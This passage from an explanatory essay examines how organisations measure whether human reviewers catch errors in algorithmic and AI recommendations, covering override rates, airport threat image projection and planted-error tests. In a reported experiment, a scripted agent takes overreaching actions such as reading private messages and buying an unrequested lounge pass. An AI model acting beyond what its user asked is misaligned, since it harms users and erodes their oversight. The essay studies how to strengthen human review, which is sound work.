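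The official rate also missed some of the disagreement. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. Clerks entered the answers to 16 of the system's 24 questions themselves, so a clerk who wanted a different result could change an answer and accept the new score, which the log would record as agreement.

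Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic violence is likely to suffer it again. Officers can overrule the score, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The same figure appears in a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, so it may be old.

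More is known about outcomes in Spain than in Poland. About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims had one of those two ratings. These figures don't show how many scores the officers should have changed. Some women with correct low scores will still come to harm, because their risk was low, not zero. If most women receive a low rating, many of the victims will have had one too. The rating also determines how much protection a woman gets, which affects what happens to her. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025.

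*Man and machine* (2026) describes research in which judges followed 70% of the recommendations made by the PSA, a risk tool for decisions about defendants awaiting trial. It also describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. A judge's high disagreement rate may therefore reflect either skill or poor judgment.

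### Alerts that doctors dismiss

In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about prescriptions. An auditor could read such high rates of disagreement as evidence of careful, independent judgment or of carelessness about patient safety.

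In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) also assessed whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of the alerts about patients' allergies and 78% of those about patients with kidney problems. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at the almost identical disagreement rates would have no reason to treat the kidney alerts as the more urgent problem.

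### Prompts from coding agents

Anthropic reported in *How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't show how many of the requests were unsafe. If nearly all were harmless, 93% may be too low. A user may also refuse a safe command because they would rather solve the problem another way, which is reasonable but doesn't mean they caught an error.

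Users can also disagree with an agent by interrupting it rather than refusing a request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Counting only refused requests would miss these interruptions. The interruption rates don't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

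### What board minutes leave out

Company boards almost never vote against the chief executive. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and recorded what each person said. Boards voted against management's proposal in 0.9% of cases and partly against it in another 1.5%.

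Votes understated how much the directors disagreed. Two of the boards thought their chief executive's budget was far too high. One demanded a new budget with large cuts, which counted as a vote against the proposal. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. At a third company, directors privately told the chief executive that he was no longer the right person for the job. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

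Boards were also more active than their votes suggest. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or failed to back management fully in a vote. But they had more than one option in only about 1% of cases. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, but it refused for months and told the parties to agree on one.

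Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did not assess whether the proposals were good, so a board that approved nearly everything may have had excellent managers or been too timid to object. Managers may also drop a proposal they expect the board to reject. Similarly, if an insurer's staff remove the AI's strangest recommendations before a doctor sees the rest, the doctor will reject very few and will have fewer errors to catch.

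In the used-car experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew which recommendations were right. Mishra and colleagues found that people who saw the plainest display rejected 35% of the advice, while those who saw the fullest rejected only 26% but made more accurate decisions.

### How to plant an error

Planted errors give an organisation the missing information, because it knows in advance that those recommendations are wrong. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan officers would notice that the AI had misread a payslip. The test has four steps:

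1. **Choose realistic errors.** The bank collects misread payslips from past files, including subtle ones, and copies the same kinds of mistake into new test files. Each test file has to contain what the officer would need to catch the error.
2. **Insert them at a known rate.** A computer picks the times and the reviewers at random, for example by replacing one file in every hundred with a test. Supervisors shouldn't know which files are tests, because they might warn the reviewers.
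3. **Stop them before they take effect.** The system keeps a hidden list of the tests and blocks any loan that an officer approves by mistake. Using invented applicants avoids delaying a real person's loan.
4. **Score catches and false alarms.** The bank counts how many planted errors each officer rejects, and how many recommendations known to be correct the same officer also rejects.

An officer who rejects every file would catch every planted error, so the bank has to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations rejected, as well as the catch rate. If an officer rejects 80% of the planted errors and 3% of the correct recommendations, discrimination is the difference, 77 points. The bank also has to decide what counts as a catch. An officer who rejects a recommended loan because of the applicant's job, without noticing the misread income, hasn't caught the error. The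 bank can usually tell whether the officer noticed it by asking for a short reason after each rejection.

### From suitcases to police reports

Airports have used this method for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that new US baggage scanners would randomly add images of guns and other threats to the X-rays and record how security staff responded. Officials hoped this technique, called *threat image projection*, would make staff more diligent as well as measure their performance.

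In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a system at a European airport that added a fictional threat to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. When the screener, the member of staff checking the X-ray, pressed a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately showed whether it had planted the item. If it had, the screener had to examine the X-ray again without the fictional item; otherwise, someone searched the bag. Screeners knew the system was monitoring them, but not which bags contained a test.

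The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. A screener whose catch rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. That would raise a covert catch rate of 79%, the average, to about 85%. How well screeners caught planted errors therefore predicted how well they caught real threats, though far from perfectly.

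A cruder version exists for AI-written documents. Axon's Draft One program writes first drafts of police reports from body camera audio. Police departments can turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors into the drafts, which officers have to remove before submitting the report. An officer who leaves an absurd sentence in place clearly hasn't read it, but one who deletes it may still overlook that the program has attributed a suspect's words to a witness. To test for that, the department would have to plant a plausible misattribution and see whether the officer checked it against the recording.

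### An agent that does more than its user asked

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that applied a similar test to AI agents. Yan recruited 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

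One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Overall they refused about 27% of the requests. A perfect reviewer would have refused 39%, but without that figure for comparison, a 27% refusal rate could look fairly vigilant.

Approval varied a lot between the seven overreaching actions. When the agent wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the group agreed. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling, and between 32% and 35% approved each of the other five. Some participants may have thought the call was a good idea. The group's approval rate for overreach falls to 32% when the call is excluded. Planted errors have the same problem if reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether they are errors.

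The other two groups received fewer requests:

| When the agent asked for approval | Requests per person | Overreaching requests approved | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Only when an AI reviewer flagged the action | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| According to rules the person had set | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The AI reviewer flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three of the required ones. Refusing every flagged action would have blocked all the overreach and only three required actions, but people in that group approved nearly half of the overreaching actions.

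People in the third group could set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, always ask, or never take. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and mostly said yes when the agent asked. They also decided on 56 actions that they had said beforehand the agent should never take, and approved 24 of them. Yet people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The third group's approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because its members saw requests only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Yan also added participants to that group after the original random assignment, though the original sample gave a similar result for how much overreach people blocked. The whole day was scripted, and no participant's own money or messages were at risk.

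### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 63% to 90%, so a manager can't tell from this result whether the reviewer misses about 10% of errors or about 37%.

As with an AI's clean record, a perfect score doesn't prove that the reviewer never misses anything. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching 30 errors in a row is (1 − *m*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. So a reviewer with no misses in 30 could still be missing almost one error in ten. The same calculations for larger tests are:

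| Planted errors | 95% interval if the reviewer catches 80% | Highest plausible miss rate if the reviewer misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | 1.0% |

Comparing reviewers with one another is harder still. Psychologists use *reliability* for the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with the rest coming from chance. At the European airport, it took 93 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7 in the first six months. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicted how reliability changed with the length of the test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

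*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 30 threats instead of 93, *k* is 0.32 and the reliability is about 0.43, so luck would account for more than half of the variation in screeners' scores. An organisation would need fewer tests if its reviewers differed more from one another than these screeners did.

A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. On average, a screener had to see 214 planted threats in six months for their score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 481 for it to reach 0.9. No screener saw enough to reach 0.9 in the last six months of the study. EU rules still require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

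A busy reviewer can reach these numbers quickly. If one case in a hundred contains a planted error, someone who reviews 400 cases a day will see 100 planted errors in 25 working days. Someone who reviews ten cases a week would need almost ten years, even with planted errors in two cases in a hundred. An organisation can combine the results of many low-volume reviewers to estimate how well the department catches errors, but it shouldn't use them to rank individual reviewers.

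### When the test is too easy

Planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones. Screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items used in the covert tests. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners judged about a third of the fictional images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method.

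The gap between the catch rates for planted and natural errors matters most when an organisation uses the planted-error rate to estimate how many errors get through. Suppose an AI makes 500 errors, and reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones. The organisation would estimate that 100 errors get through, when the actual number is 200.

The best remedy is to plant copies of mistakes the AI has actually made, although this leaves out mistakes nobody has discovered yet. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative set of test items and accounting for how hard each one is to spot. In the coding-agent study, most participants fixed one defect and almost nobody fixed another. If reviewers were tested on different defects, one who happened to get the easy ones would look far better than an equally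 careful colleague.

### When errors are rare

People miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%. Later research suggests that people searching for rare items become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

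Experiments on AI advice probably overstate how well reviewers perform at work. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the agent's actions went too far, and in the used-car experiment, 25% of the advice was wrong. A reviewer whose AI is wrong once in 200 cases may well be less alert than the people in either experiment.

Planting errors makes errors more common. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and an organisation plants errors in another 1%, reviewers meet twice as many errors. That may help them catch the natural ones, which is one reason airports plant fake threats. But if it does, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If an organisation tests its reviewers for a month and stops after a good result, they may become less alert again.

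Reviewers may also check less when they believe errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this using AI models as reviewers of short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the writer made a tenth as many mistakes as it really did, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they knew the true error rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. Because the reviewers were AI models, these percentages can't be used as estimates for human reviewers. An organisation could run the same experiment on its own staff by giving two groups different, honest descriptions of the AI's record.

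Planted errors can also make checking worthwhile again for a reviewer whose AI is rarely wrong. In Lijo's model, if an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and causes 600 minutes of trouble if missed, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and the organisation plants errors in another 1% of cases, a reviewer who cares about catching both sees an error rate of 1.5%, which is above that threshold. The reviewer then does more checking than the model would justify for the AI's own errors, but this may still be sensible if some errors are much worse than average.

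### Learning the pattern, and being deceived

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. The European airport used two sets of about 1,000 fictional images and replaced at least 10% each year. A screener tested at the average rate for all four years would have seen about 2,760 tests, so many of the images would have come up more than once. The average catch rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned the images. As more scores approached 100%, the test also became worse at distinguishing between screeners. In the last six months, it needed 189 planted threats to be as reliable as it had been with 93 at the start.

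The same could happen in an office. If every planted loan error is a misread payslip, officers will learn to check the payslip and stop looking at anything else. They might also notice that test applicants have unusual names or test files always arrive in the morning. An organisation can reduce this by changing the errors regularly and keeping back a kind that reviewers haven't seen. If they catch 90% of the familiar errors and 40% of the new kind, they have learned to look for the errors used in earlier tests.

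Planting errors also involves some deception. Reviewers who discover secret tests may resent them and become less willing to report their own mistakes. Telling reviewers that tests take place, but not when, avoids most of the dishonesty, and the European airport did this. Covert tests are more deceptive, but Buser and colleagues recommend using them alongside planted images, because screeners who see threats only in tests may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it hasn't planted anything. A loan officer who learns that a suspicious file isn't a test could likewise assume that the file is sound, so the system should reveal whether it was a test only after the officer has finished with it.

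The tests also take up reviewers' time, and a technical fault could let a planted error take effect. A false entry in a real patient's record could cause harm, unlike a blocked loan to an invented applicant, so hospitals should keep test cases completely separate from real records, even if this makes the tests a little easier to recognise. Penalties can also cause harm, because a reviewer who loses pay for each missed test but nothing for a false alarm will start rejecting anything doubtful, including many correct recommendations.

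### Checking the cheaper signs

It is impractical to plant errors everywhere, but a limited number can show which process markers are worth collecting. Suppose a bank plants 400 misread incomes over a year and then checks its logs. Officers opened the payslip in 250 of those files and caught 200 of the errors (80%). In the other 150 files, they caught 15 (10%). At this bank, opening the payslip would be a useful sign that an officer would have caught a misread income, but it might not indicate whether the same officer would catch a forged payslip.

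Review time is harder to test this way, because finding an error makes a review longer. The bank can avoid this problem by measuring the time officers spend on the ordinary approvals just before each planted error. If officers catch more planted errors after spending longer on those approvals, finding the errors can't have caused the extra time. The bank should compare each officer's slower periods with their own faster ones, but even then the result wouldn't show that making officers slow down would help.

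A bank that tests 20 markers at once should expect about one to look useful by chance, so it should check whether the markers that look promising in the first batch of planted errors also predict catches in a second batch. It can then use the markers that pass on thousands of ordinary approvals, and repeat the test from time to time in case officers have started opening payslips without reading them.

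The disagreement rate also becomes more useful once planted errors have supplied the missing numbers. Suppose officers reject 6% of ordinary recommendations, 80% of planted errors and 2% of recommendations known to be correct. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the AI's error rate:

*w* = (6% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 5.1%

In 10,000 recommendations, the AI would make about 510 errors and the officers would miss about 100 of them. If natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, and officers catch only 60% of the natural ones, the AI's error rate would be 6.9% and the officers would miss about 280 errors. The disagreement rate is 6% in both cases, so the bank's estimate depends mainly on how realistic its planted errors are.
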